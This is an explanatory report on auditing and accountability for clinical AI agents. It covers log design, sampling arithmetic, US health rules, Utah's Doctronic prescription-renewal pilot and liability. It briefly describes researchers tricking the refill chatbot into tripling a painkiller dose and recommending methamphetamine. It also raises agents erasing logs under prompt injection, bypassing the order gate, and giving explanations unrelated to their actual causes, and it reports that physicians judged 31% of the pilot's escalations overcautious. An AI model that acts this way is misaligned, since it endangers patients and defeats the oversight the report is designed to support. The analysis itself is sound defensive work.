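| Request | Dr. Lee, 08:57: "Correct this patient's potassium" |
| Who acted | Potassium agent 2, on behalf of Dr. Lee |
| Versions | Model 5.1, prompt 14, tool list 6 |
| Data the model received | Potassium 3.3 (today, 06:10); kidney function normal (February 28); 40 mEq of potassium already given today |
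| Tool call | `orderMedication(patient="4471", drug="potassium chloride", dose=40, unit="mEq", route="oral")` |
| Rules applied | Potassium rules, version 9: all passed; daily total 80 mEq |
| Limits in force | Daily cap 80 mEq; Dr. Shah raised it from 40 on March 1 |
| Approval | Dr. Lee, 09:01:40, after 6 seconds; valid for one order |
| What the approver saw | Saved screen: drug, dose, route and potassium result, but no kidney result |
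| Result | EHR accepted order 77120 at 09:02:15 |
| Link to the previous entry | Digest of entry 88212 |

Suppose the patient's potassium is dangerously high the next morning. From this entry, but not from the tool call alone, the stranger can tell that the agent stayed within its limits, that the kidney result was three days old, that Dr. Lee's screen didn't show it, and that the old daily cap would have blocked the order.

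Records can easily omit which software version was in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system that notices delays in following up abnormal test results and suspects that its note-drafting assistant is responsible. Investigators would need to know which version and prompt were active at each visit, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits. In practice, this information is often spread across vendor documents, software settings and emails.

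Ojewale and colleagues also want approvals and exceptions recorded separately, with the reasons for them. Dr. Shah's change to the cap should therefore have its own entry, and so should any change made by an unusual route, like the Toronto budget increase that bypassed the approval step. The log should also include refused orders, because a series of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is testing a limit.

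### What a list of tool calls misses

The data the model received are probably the hardest part to record, because they differ from the patient's chart. During a long job, the software around the model replaces older text with a summary to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which these summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. If a doctor had said that the patient couldn't swallow tablets and the summary omitted it, the order for oral potassium would look normal in a list of tool calls. The log should therefore show what each summary left out.

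To find out how much such details matter, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 simulated jobs and planted a fault in half of them, such as an agent reusing an old approval after the system had returned to an earlier state. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while full records revealed 98.3% and raised no false alarms. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to reveal, so the full records would probably do worse in a real hospital. The tool log's low score is more believable, because the log doesn't contain the information needed to reveal the faults it missed.

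They also tested which parts of the record mattered. With full records, software traced 98.3% of the faults to the step that caused them. This fell to 48.3% when the records no longer linked each piece of text to its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends also recording which later steps used each result. If the laboratory then corrected a blood test, the hospital could find every order that had relied on the wrong value.

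Detailed records take little storage or time to create. Shah and Kathrotia's averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Reviewing them takes more work. PhysicianBench tasks took 27 tool calls on average, and Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a reviewer with a complete log still has to work out which steps matter for a given conclusion. Their software draws a graph that connects each conclusion to the steps and files behind it.

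The log also contains patient data, so it needs its own protection. Shah and Kathrotia suggest putting coded identifiers in the log and keeping the full text in a separate store with restricted access.

### Identity and tampering

The agent needs its own identity, and each log entry should also name the person it acted for. If the agent used Dr. Lee's login to order potassium at 3 a.m. while she was asleep, the log would show the order as hers. Nobody could separate her mistakes from the agent's or calculate an error rate for either.

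The agent must not be able to edit the log. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it erase the evidence, or it might delete entries while trying to clean up after a mistake. Software outside the model should write each entry to a store that the agent can't change.

To reveal tampering, Shah and Kathrotia's records form a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before it. If someone alters entry 500, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry. An administrator with full control of the store could do that, so the hospital should regularly send the latest digest to an outside organization.

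A hash chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. If the agent found another route into the EHR, the log would still pass its hash check but would lack the actions taken that way. The hospital can look for such gaps by comparing the log with the EHR's own list of orders. An order under the agent's name without a matching log entry means something bypassed the gate.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

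Dinc and Ardic recommend audit trails that document the agent's reasoning path. Such a trail can help an investigator decide where to look, but the recorded reasoning is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, with no guarantee that it matches what caused the order. Good explanations for potassium orders usually mention checking the patient's kidneys, so the model might write that it did this for that reason alone.

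Parts of the explanation are easy to check. If the explanation includes a kidney test lookup, there should be a tool call for it. But the lookup doesn't prove that the result influenced the dose. To test that, an investigator could run the same model version on the same inputs many times, then change only the kidney result and see whether the dose changes. This is another reason to record the versions and the data, though the vendor may have retired the model by then.

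### What existing rules require

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has required audit controls for many years. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, available on the government's eCFR site, requires hospitals to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic patient data, review logs regularly and give each user a unique identifier. The rule limits access to authorized people "or software programs", so it clearly allows for software users, but it doesn't specify whether an agent needs a separate identifier from the doctor who uses it.

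The rule also doesn't list what a log entry must contain. A hospital could probably comply with a log that showed the potassium order but not the prompt version or the approval screen. The hospital must keep required documentation for six years, though the rule doesn't explicitly include every raw log. The health department has proposed stricter security rules but has pushed back the expected date of the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

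Rules for certified EHR software are more specific. eCFR's *Standards for health information technology to protect electronic health information* requires logs to follow an industry standard for their contents, use synchronized clocks and record changes to users' privileges. These logs would show someone giving the agent access to a new type of record, but might not show Dr. Shah's change to the potassium cap, because the cap is a setting in the hospital's gate.

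ONC, the federal health IT office, proposed removing the certification requirements for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation*, 2026). The final rule, issued in October, kept every privacy and security requirement, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, 2026). In that rule, ONC also says it wants future data connections to "move beyond read-only interactions" (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). More software will then be able to change records, which makes good logs more important.

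21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records in research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as drug trials. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of entries that create, change or delete a record, and a change must not hide the earlier version. Each electronic signature must state its meaning, such as review or approval, and belongs to one person, so an agent can't sign for a scientist. But Part 11 concentrates on changes to records, so an audit trail could comply without showing what an agent had read before it made a change.

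In the FHIR health-data standard, an AuditEvent describes who did what to which data, when, and whether it worked. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, including who or what produced it, on whose behalf and from which sources. Both can name software as the actor and point to a policy behind the action, such as the gate's potassium rules. Together they cover much of the potassium entry, but neither has a dedicated field for the prompt version or the screen the approver saw. A hospital can add these as extensions, though another hospital's software may not be able to interpret them.

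### How many cases to check

If a share p of an agent's actions are failures, the chance that n randomly chosen actions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the hospital needs to check enough actions that

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.**

This takes 299 cases at a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. If each check took four and a half minutes, the first audit would take about 22 hours and the second about 225.

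The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate p when an audit finds no failures. For small p, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, where n is the number of cases checked. So 300 cases without a failure rule out a rate much above 1%, but they can't show that the rate is zero. If the auditor finds one failure in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If she recognizes only a share s of them, she sees failures at a rate of p × s, and the upper limit after n apparently clean cases becomes 3/(n × s). Doctors in the planted-error study of patient messages caught roughly 30% of wrong drafts. An auditor who did no better would need to check about 1,000 cases to be confident of catching at least one failure if 1% of cases fail. After 300 apparently clean cases, her upper limit would be 3.3%. Later results can help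 her recognize failures. For example, a repeat blood test might show that a potassium order was wrong even though it looked reasonable when the agent placed it.

The cases must also be independent. In the Mayo Clinic study, 112 patients produced all 1,285 exchanges with the AI assistant, and Collaco and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow. If the assistant misunderstood one patient's operation, it could get all of that patient's questions wrong, so 300 exchanges with 30 patients are less informative than 300 exchanges with 300 different patients. The count must also restart when the model or prompt changes, because the old cases may not represent the new system.

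### Which cases to check

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it wastes most of the auditor's time if failures are concentrated in a few kinds of order. Suppose an agent places 10,000 medication orders a month and the hospital can check 500 of them. Of the 10,000, 500 are for patients with failing kidneys, and 4% of these are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the other 9,500. An auditor who catches every error she checks would find about 2 wrong orders in a random sample of 500, but 20 if she checked only the kidney patients' orders.

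That risk-weighted audit would miss all 19 of the other wrong orders, and its 4% failure rate would be about ten times the true overall rate. The hospital could instead check 400 orders for kidney patients and 100 random orders from the rest. The 100 would usually contain no errors, but if an update raised the error rate among the other patients to 5%, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one. The hospital would weight each group's result by its share of all orders to get an overall rate.

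Logs can also help identify risky cases. Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring how often clinicians override the agent and looking for abnormal patterns of action. A sudden drop in overrides, for example, should prompt a closer look at the approved orders.

Software can check every entry instead of a sample. Fixed rules can find a missing approval, a reused approval or an order above the cap. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, fixed checks on the full records caught 91.7% of the planted faults. The checks missed only cases where a summary had lost a constraint but kept all the exact terms the software compared.

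A second model can look for errors that the rules can't express. The judge in the Mayo study put the assistant's accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' estimate of 72.2%. The estimates were close partly because the judge's mistakes nearly canceled out. It rejected 50 correct answers, half of them as incomplete or too vague, and accepted 35 wrong ones. A judge can therefore estimate the overall error rate well and still be unreliable about individual patients. Collaco and colleagues also cite a study of community health workers' questions in which the best judge matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria.

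The main danger in using a model to audit a model is that both make the same mistake. The Mayo judge ran on the same model as the assistant and received the passages the assistant had retrieved, although it also had its own knowledge base. If a misleading passage led the assistant to a wrong answer, it might also lead the judge to accept that answer. A different model that fetches the patient's data itself should share fewer errors with the assistant, though models trained on similar text may still give the same wrong answer.

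Hiding the doctor's decision from the auditing model would also help. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that an agent asked to verify a clinician's tentative diagnosis may confirm it because the clinician proposed it. An auditing model that had been told Dr. Lee approved the potassium order might agree with her too readily.

People still have to check some of the orders that the auditing model passes, and finding its misses this way can take a lot of work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 orders are wrong, and the model flags 90% of the wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones. Ten wrong orders would remain among the roughly 9,400 it passed, and a perfect human auditor would have to check about 2,400 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting 100 known errors in the model's queue would take less work and would measure its catch rate. But planted errors test only for mistakes that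 somebody has thought of, so the hospital also needs some random human checks.

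## What has happened since Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. Utah patients who have run out of refills can pay $4 to renew a prescription for another 30, 60 or 90 days without seeing a doctor. The plan was for doctors to approve every renewal at first and then reduce their involvement in stages, so the pilot tests giving an AI system some of a doctor's authority over real patients' prescriptions.

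The system completed fewer than 600 renewals in its first nine months, and doctors were still reviewing every order in July. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but 600 renewals are too few to show that the system could safely work alone. Utah's medical licensing board and the state's AI office disagree about whether anyone should renew these drugs without seeing the patient's blood tests.

### What the system may do

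*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) explains that state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah avoided this obstacle with a regulatory sandbox, in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspends certain rules while a company tests a product. The limits on Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

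Suppose a woman needs more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. She proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs her pill bottle. Software checks that the name on the label matches hers and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network with records of patients' prescriptions, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose. If the records show a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

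Next, the chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests she is supposed to have. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy with a label showing that an AI system produced it.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The system can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. The system must escalate a case when it finds conflicting information, when the patient may have a complication from the drug, or when the case is too complex. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

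Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A program can check whether a drug is on the list, but the agreement doesn't define how complex a case must be before a physician takes over.

The difference matters if somebody manipulates the model. In March, security researchers said they had tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They used Doctronic's public chatbot, and the Utah service has some separate safeguards. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances. If those stops are outside the model, a fooled chatbot could recommend methamphetamine but couldn't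 prescribe it. The stops wouldn't help if a patient hid a symptom to get her refill or had a problem she didn't know about.

### How doctors are supposed to step back

In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews it afterwards. In the third, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. On Liu and Liu's scale, the first phase is A2 (human-confirmed execution) and the other two are A3 (bounded delegated action).

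Accounts differ on how long the first two phases last. The signed agreement puts the first 250 patients in phase one and the next 1,000 in phase two, without dividing them by drug type. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians had to review 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. Deseret News (2026) described a similar rule in April, with nine classes, which matches the number in the agreement's drug list.

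The contract counts patients overall, but the company appears to follow a stricter rule. The AI office may have changed the protocol, which it can do in writing. Under the contract, patients also weren't supposed to pay for identity checks, but Medical Economics reports, citing the company, that the $4 fee covers them.

The stricter rule, which counts by drug class, is much better. If the 250 patients were counted across all 192 drugs, each drug would average 1.3 patients, so phase one could end before a doctor had reviewed a single renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner. Counting by class would require 250 reviews for blood thinners and related drugs, a class of only five drugs. One of the five is aspirin, though, so even this rule doesn't guarantee many reviews of the riskier ones.

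The pilot was still in phase one on April 21, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). The latest clear confirmation of the phase is from early July, when Perrone reported that doctors were reviewing all refill orders and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

The volume of renewals suggests that the system hadn't got much further by the end of September. If the company counts completed renewals by class, at most two of the nine classes could have reached 250, and none could have reached the 1,250 needed to enter phase three. At that pace, all nine classes would take at least 14 years to get through both phases. If the company instead counts every request, whether or not it led to a renewal, they would take about three and a half years.

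The agreement, however, lasted only 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service was still available in November 2026, presumably under that extension. Unless the pilot grows a lot, it will probably end before most of the drug classes reach the phase it was designed to test.

### What the results show

In May, Utah released results for cases that physicians had reviewed. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to ACDIS's *News: Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

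Out of 100 requests, then, the system would recommend about 66 renewals that a physician would accept and 6 that a physician wouldn't be ready to approve. It would escalate 19 requests for good reason and 9 unnecessarily. The AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't in a hurry to reduce it. That seems right, since an unnecessary escalation mostly just takes some of a doctor's time.

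In the formula for when review pays, the 9% can serve as the share of proposed actions that reviewers stop. If a review costs $10, as in the invented refill clinic, review is worthwhile when sending one of the stopped renewals without the extra information would cost more than $111 on average. Most of the missing tests would probably have been normal. But if one in 450 of the stopped renewals would have led to a $50,000 hospital stay, avoiding those stays would by itself cover the cost of the reviews.

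The 91% agreement rate may overstate the system's accuracy. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the system and the physician could both miss it and still count as agreeing. The physicians also weren't tested with planted errors, so the results can't show how many bad renewals they missed.

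The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

That is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the state's May results. The two figures may have different denominators. The 72% could cover only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 could include patients who asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or gave up at the identity check. If many patients gave up, the service is less convenient than it looks. If most of the other 1,700 requests went to doctors, the service is saving them less work than its supporters hoped.

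Doctronic reports 97% agreement between its AI and human doctors, and no adverse events. By the autumn, the state had only begun to review the company's figures, using 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians, apparently from this group of volunteers, disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

It isn't clear how many renewals the volunteers checked. If they checked 600 and flagged 13, the rate was 2.2%, though the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. If they checked only 300, the rate was 4.3%. A flagged renewal isn't necessarily harmful, but two physicians independently rejecting the same decision is better evidence of a mistake than one physician wanting another blood test.

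The absence of adverse events is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By the 3/n rule, 600 renewals without a harm would still be compatible with a true rate as high as one in 200. This limit assumes the company hears about every harm. A patient who bleeds after renewing a blood thinner will go to an emergency department, where nobody may think to tell Doctronic. If the company heard about only half of the harms, the limit would be one in 100.

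Phase three would provide even less information at the current volume. The system has completed fewer than 67 renewals a month, so a 10% sample would give physicians at most 7 to check. After a year without finding a mistake, they still couldn't rule out an error rate of almost 4%. The state should set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

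The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

The board's best argument is that a refill request gives a doctor a chance to notice changes in the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation is different. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his example of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer. The drug was right when the doctor prescribed it but could now cause dangerous bleeding. The board also warned that patients without physician contact could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

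A pharmacist can catch some of these changes. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic who points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, which Doctronic can't do. That is a good reason to label the AI's renewals, though a busy pharmacist who sees the label may not have time to take the measurement.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. It replied on April 21 that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program was already meeting the standard of care. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, that the system would authorize refills without a doctor. The state did say that it would require consistent safety in each phase before starting the next, and that it could cancel the pilot at any time.

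The board had also complained that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals first. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor. The state says several medical professionals reviewed the design before launch and that it adopted many of their changes. It also invited the board to examine the pilot's data.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a stronger case in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, arguing that refusing a renewal can also be dangerous. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A man whose doctor retires might stop taking his blood-pressure tablets when they run out. The office cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

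The office also compared Doctronic with the ways people get refills now. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each chart. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's authorization. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a standard that some existing services don't meet.

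This argument has some merit, but the office itself pointed out some of its weaknesses. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Past test results are also most useful in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for. An emergency refill is meant to last until the patient reaches her doctor, whereas Doctronic may replace several visits in a row.

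The 125,000 figure also does not show how many lives the pilot could save. People skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and a quick renewal fixes none of these. After about three months, the AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. That is a serious problem because the pilot is small. If it never reaches those phases, Utah may not learn whether patients with easier renewals take their medicine more reliably.

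### Can a drug list make up for missing blood tests?

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues published *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

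Metformin, a diabetes drug, can be dangerous if a patient's kidneys fail. A rule that sends patients with poor kidney function to a doctor is useless if the software doesn't have their kidney test results. Surescripts can show that a patient filled her metformin prescription in June, but not that her kidneys got worse in August. The chatbot can ask whether she has had her blood test, but she may truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result was bad.

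The AI office's main reply was that the drug list already deals with this. It said the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that a full medical record would add only modest protection for the rest. But later in the same memorandum, it asked for additional safeguards for several drugs on the list.

| Drug | Main use | What the AI office asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Removal from the list, along with similar drugs |
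| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results on file, and a physician visit at about day 90 |
| Prednisone, long-term | Inflammation | A physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

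These requests are sensible, but they undermine the claim that the list is enough. If apixaban needs current laboratory results before each release, it isn't a drug for which those results hardly matter. Flecainide had also passed reviews by the company and by Utah clinicians, who had removed several other drugs before launch. The office called for its removal only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. About seven months in, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counted 191 drugs, one fewer than in the agreement.

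Other drugs on the list raise the same problem. Nonalgorithmic names levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan as medicines that need blood tests for safe use. The list also includes spironolactone, which can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The memorandum doesn't require a recent blood test for any of these three. It doesn't require one for metformin either, though the office gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

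The May results also suggest that the restricted list did not make up for the missing records. The reviewing physicians saw only drugs on the list, yet they wanted more information for 9% of the renewals that the system recommended. That figure should have been close to zero if the list had been enough.

Still, the list works well for many of its 192 drugs, including vitamins, laxatives and hay-fever tablets. A patient renewing cetirizine for allergies, for example, doesn't need a kidney test first. Whether the system needs a patient's records depends on the drug.

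The AI office considered three general policies. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's medical record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under the middle option, which the office recommended, Doctronic would encourage the patient to accept one of these steps and would record the reason if the patient declined both. The third option was to change nothing.

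The strict policy would make it needlessly hard for someone without a regular doctor to renew her allergy tablets. The middle policy would produce useful data on why people decline, but it is too weak for metformin, because a patient could decline both offers and still get her renewal without anyone seeing her kidney test.

It would be better to make the requirement depend on the drug, as the office already proposed for blood thinners. A permission gate could let vitamin renewals through but hold renewals of metformin, spironolactone and levothyroxine unless it could retrieve a recent result for the relevant test. This would delay renewals for some patients who have no records. Doctronic already offers a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear, according to Medical Economics, and a physician could order the missing test during that visit. Some patients would give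 up instead, so the state should count how many do.

### Acne prescriptions and outside evaluators

In October, Utah went beyond renewals and authorized Nolla Health to use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Patients don't need to visit a doctor, but a doctor must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

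A first prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Acne is a fairly safe condition to start with, but some acne drugs can harm a fetus, so the choice of drugs matters here too. Nolla's physician review has three stages, and if these resemble Doctronic's, doctors could eventually be reviewing cases after patients have started treatment. They would still review every case, but this would be A3 instead of A2.

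The expansion also includes postpartum physical therapy, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion Health is testing AI refills in behavioral health under a separate agreement.

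Outside evaluation is a clear improvement on Doctronic's pilot, in which the company supplied the figures and volunteers checked them months later. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share patient data with auditors vetted by the office, once it has removed information that identifies individual patients. The auditors could then check whether a prescription fitted the patient's answers, but they couldn't easily find out whether the patient later went to a hospital with a reaction to the drug. To measure harm, somebody with access to both the prescription and hospital records would have to link them before removing the names.

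## Who is answerable for an agent's action, and what does the law require?

If an auditor traces a patient's injury to an agent's order, whether a clinician approved the order greatly affects who has to pay and whether anyone can lose a license. In the invented hospital log, Dr. Lee approved the potassium order after six seconds on a screen that didn't show the kidney result. Suppose a newer test had shown the patient's kidneys failing, the agent had missed it, and the extra potassium stopped the patient's heart long enough to cause brain damage.

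American courts have little experience with LLM agents in medicine, so they would probably apply the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, which vary by state.

### When a doctor approved the order

Dr. Lee is the easiest person to sue. To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a competent clinician would have been, and caused the injury. Dr. Lee was treating this patient, and a careful doctor would have looked for the latest kidney test. She can't easily blame the agent, because she became responsible for the order when she approved it.

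The hospital usually answers for its employees' mistakes, and here it also made its own mistake by choosing a screen that left out the kidney result. The hospital pharmacist who released the drug could also have looked up the newer test and may share the blame.

The developer's agent made the original mistake, but a claim against the developer is harder to win. The patient would need experts and internal documents to show that the software was defective, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. The developer would also argue that it sold the agent for use under a doctor's review, so Dr. Lee was supposed to catch the error. Drug makers have a similar defense, since they can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

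Regulators seldom pay damages. The state medical board could suspend Dr. Lee's license, but it has no license to take from the agent.

Contracts can then shift the cost. A developer may require the hospital to indemnify it, which means paying the developer's damages and legal bills. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to Dr. Lee. With an indemnification clause, the hospital pays the developer's $500,000 as well as its own $300,000, and the developer has much less reason to fix the agent.

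On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for who should answer for the decisions, actions and failures of clinical AI, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and opposes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). It is a proposal and doesn't change anyone's contract.

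### When nobody approved it

Now suppose the hospital had let the agent order small oral doses of potassium on its own, so the same order went through without Dr. Lee. She would still be the patient's doctor and could be at fault for ignoring a later warning, but she didn't make this decision. More of the responsibility would fall on whoever set the agent's scope, much as a doctor who signs a standing order for flu vaccines is responsible for its contents. If the protocol let the agent rely on a three-day-old kidney test, that would be good evidence against the hospital.

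The developer also loses its best argument, that a doctor approved the order and should have caught the error. The pharmacist becomes the last person who can stop the order. A hospital that delegates to save its doctors' time may therefore just move their work and legal risk to the pharmacy.

The patient may still have a harder case than before. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, the hospital can argue that delegating was the careful choice, even though this patient was harmed. Negligence law compensates people only for harm caused by carelessness, so a patient injured by a well-run system could get nothing. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. It would help this patient if the court treated the agent's mistake as a defect.

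### Blame without control

Many people object that an approver like Dr. Lee is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Beyond Automation Bias with a Human Signature*, an essay by the software vendor OpenCoreEMR, describes a night-shift nurse who has a few seconds to supervise an agent while under pressure to work faster. It argues that this arrangement wrongs the nurse even if no patient is harmed.

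The evidence on reviewers strengthens the objection. Doctors in the planted-error study caught only about 30% of wrong drafts, so a hospital can know in advance that its approvers will miss most errors and still rely on their signatures. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes a JAMA opinion piece arguing that insisting on a doctor in the loop may even make outcomes worse.

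A patient needs somebody to hold responsible, and an agent has no money, insurance or license. A named doctor usually has all three, and a patient can complain about her without first finding out how the software works. A doctor who will answer for an agent's orders also has a reason to refuse to use a bad agent. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that physicians should keep responsibility for clinical judgment.

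This is a good argument for making somebody answerable, but not necessarily the person who clicked "approve". Dr. Lee should answer for what she could have found with the time and information she had, and the hospital should answer for the rest. If she had five minutes and spent six seconds, the fault is largely hers. But the hospital is largely at fault if it gave her 200 orders to approve in an hour, since that left her 18 seconds for each.

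A hospital can settle much of this in advance. AMA's *Implement health AI first decide who's accountable* makes establishing accountability the first step in adopting AI. For a delegated action, the hospital could name the person who approved the scope and give that person the power to suspend the agent. *Ethical Governance of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson et al., 2026) proposes auditable ethical reasoning for agents that act with little or no real-time oversight. An audit trail might help an investigator, but it does not itself compensate a patient.

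### Doctronic's terms of service

Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, tried to limit its liability through its terms. In Section 8.2, it stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services create no doctor-patient relationship. It also disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care or from misinterpretation of the platform's output, and capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

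These terms matter more once the system renews prescriptions without a physician's prior review. An injured patient can at least try to sue a physician who reviewed the renewal. Without that review, the obvious defendant is the company, and its terms deny the relationship that a malpractice claim normally depends on.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed these changes:

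- delete the malpractice clause and put nothing in its place
- delete the denial of a doctor-patient relationship for AI renewals
- stop applying the damages cap to claims about renewal decisions
- make comparable revisions to related disclaimers in three other sections

The office worried that a court might read the disclaimers as limiting the duty of care that the office expected of Doctronic. A court might instead refuse to enforce them, since many American courts are hostile to agreements in which patients give up malpractice claims in advance. Even if the disclaimers are unenforceable, patients who read that they can recover at most $200 may never consult a lawyer.

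The cap also gives the company less reason to be careful. If the invented refill clinic could lose no more than $200 on a wrong refill, each $10 review would save it only $3.60. Removing the cap would bring the company's calculation much closer to the patient's.

### When the FDA treats software as a medical device

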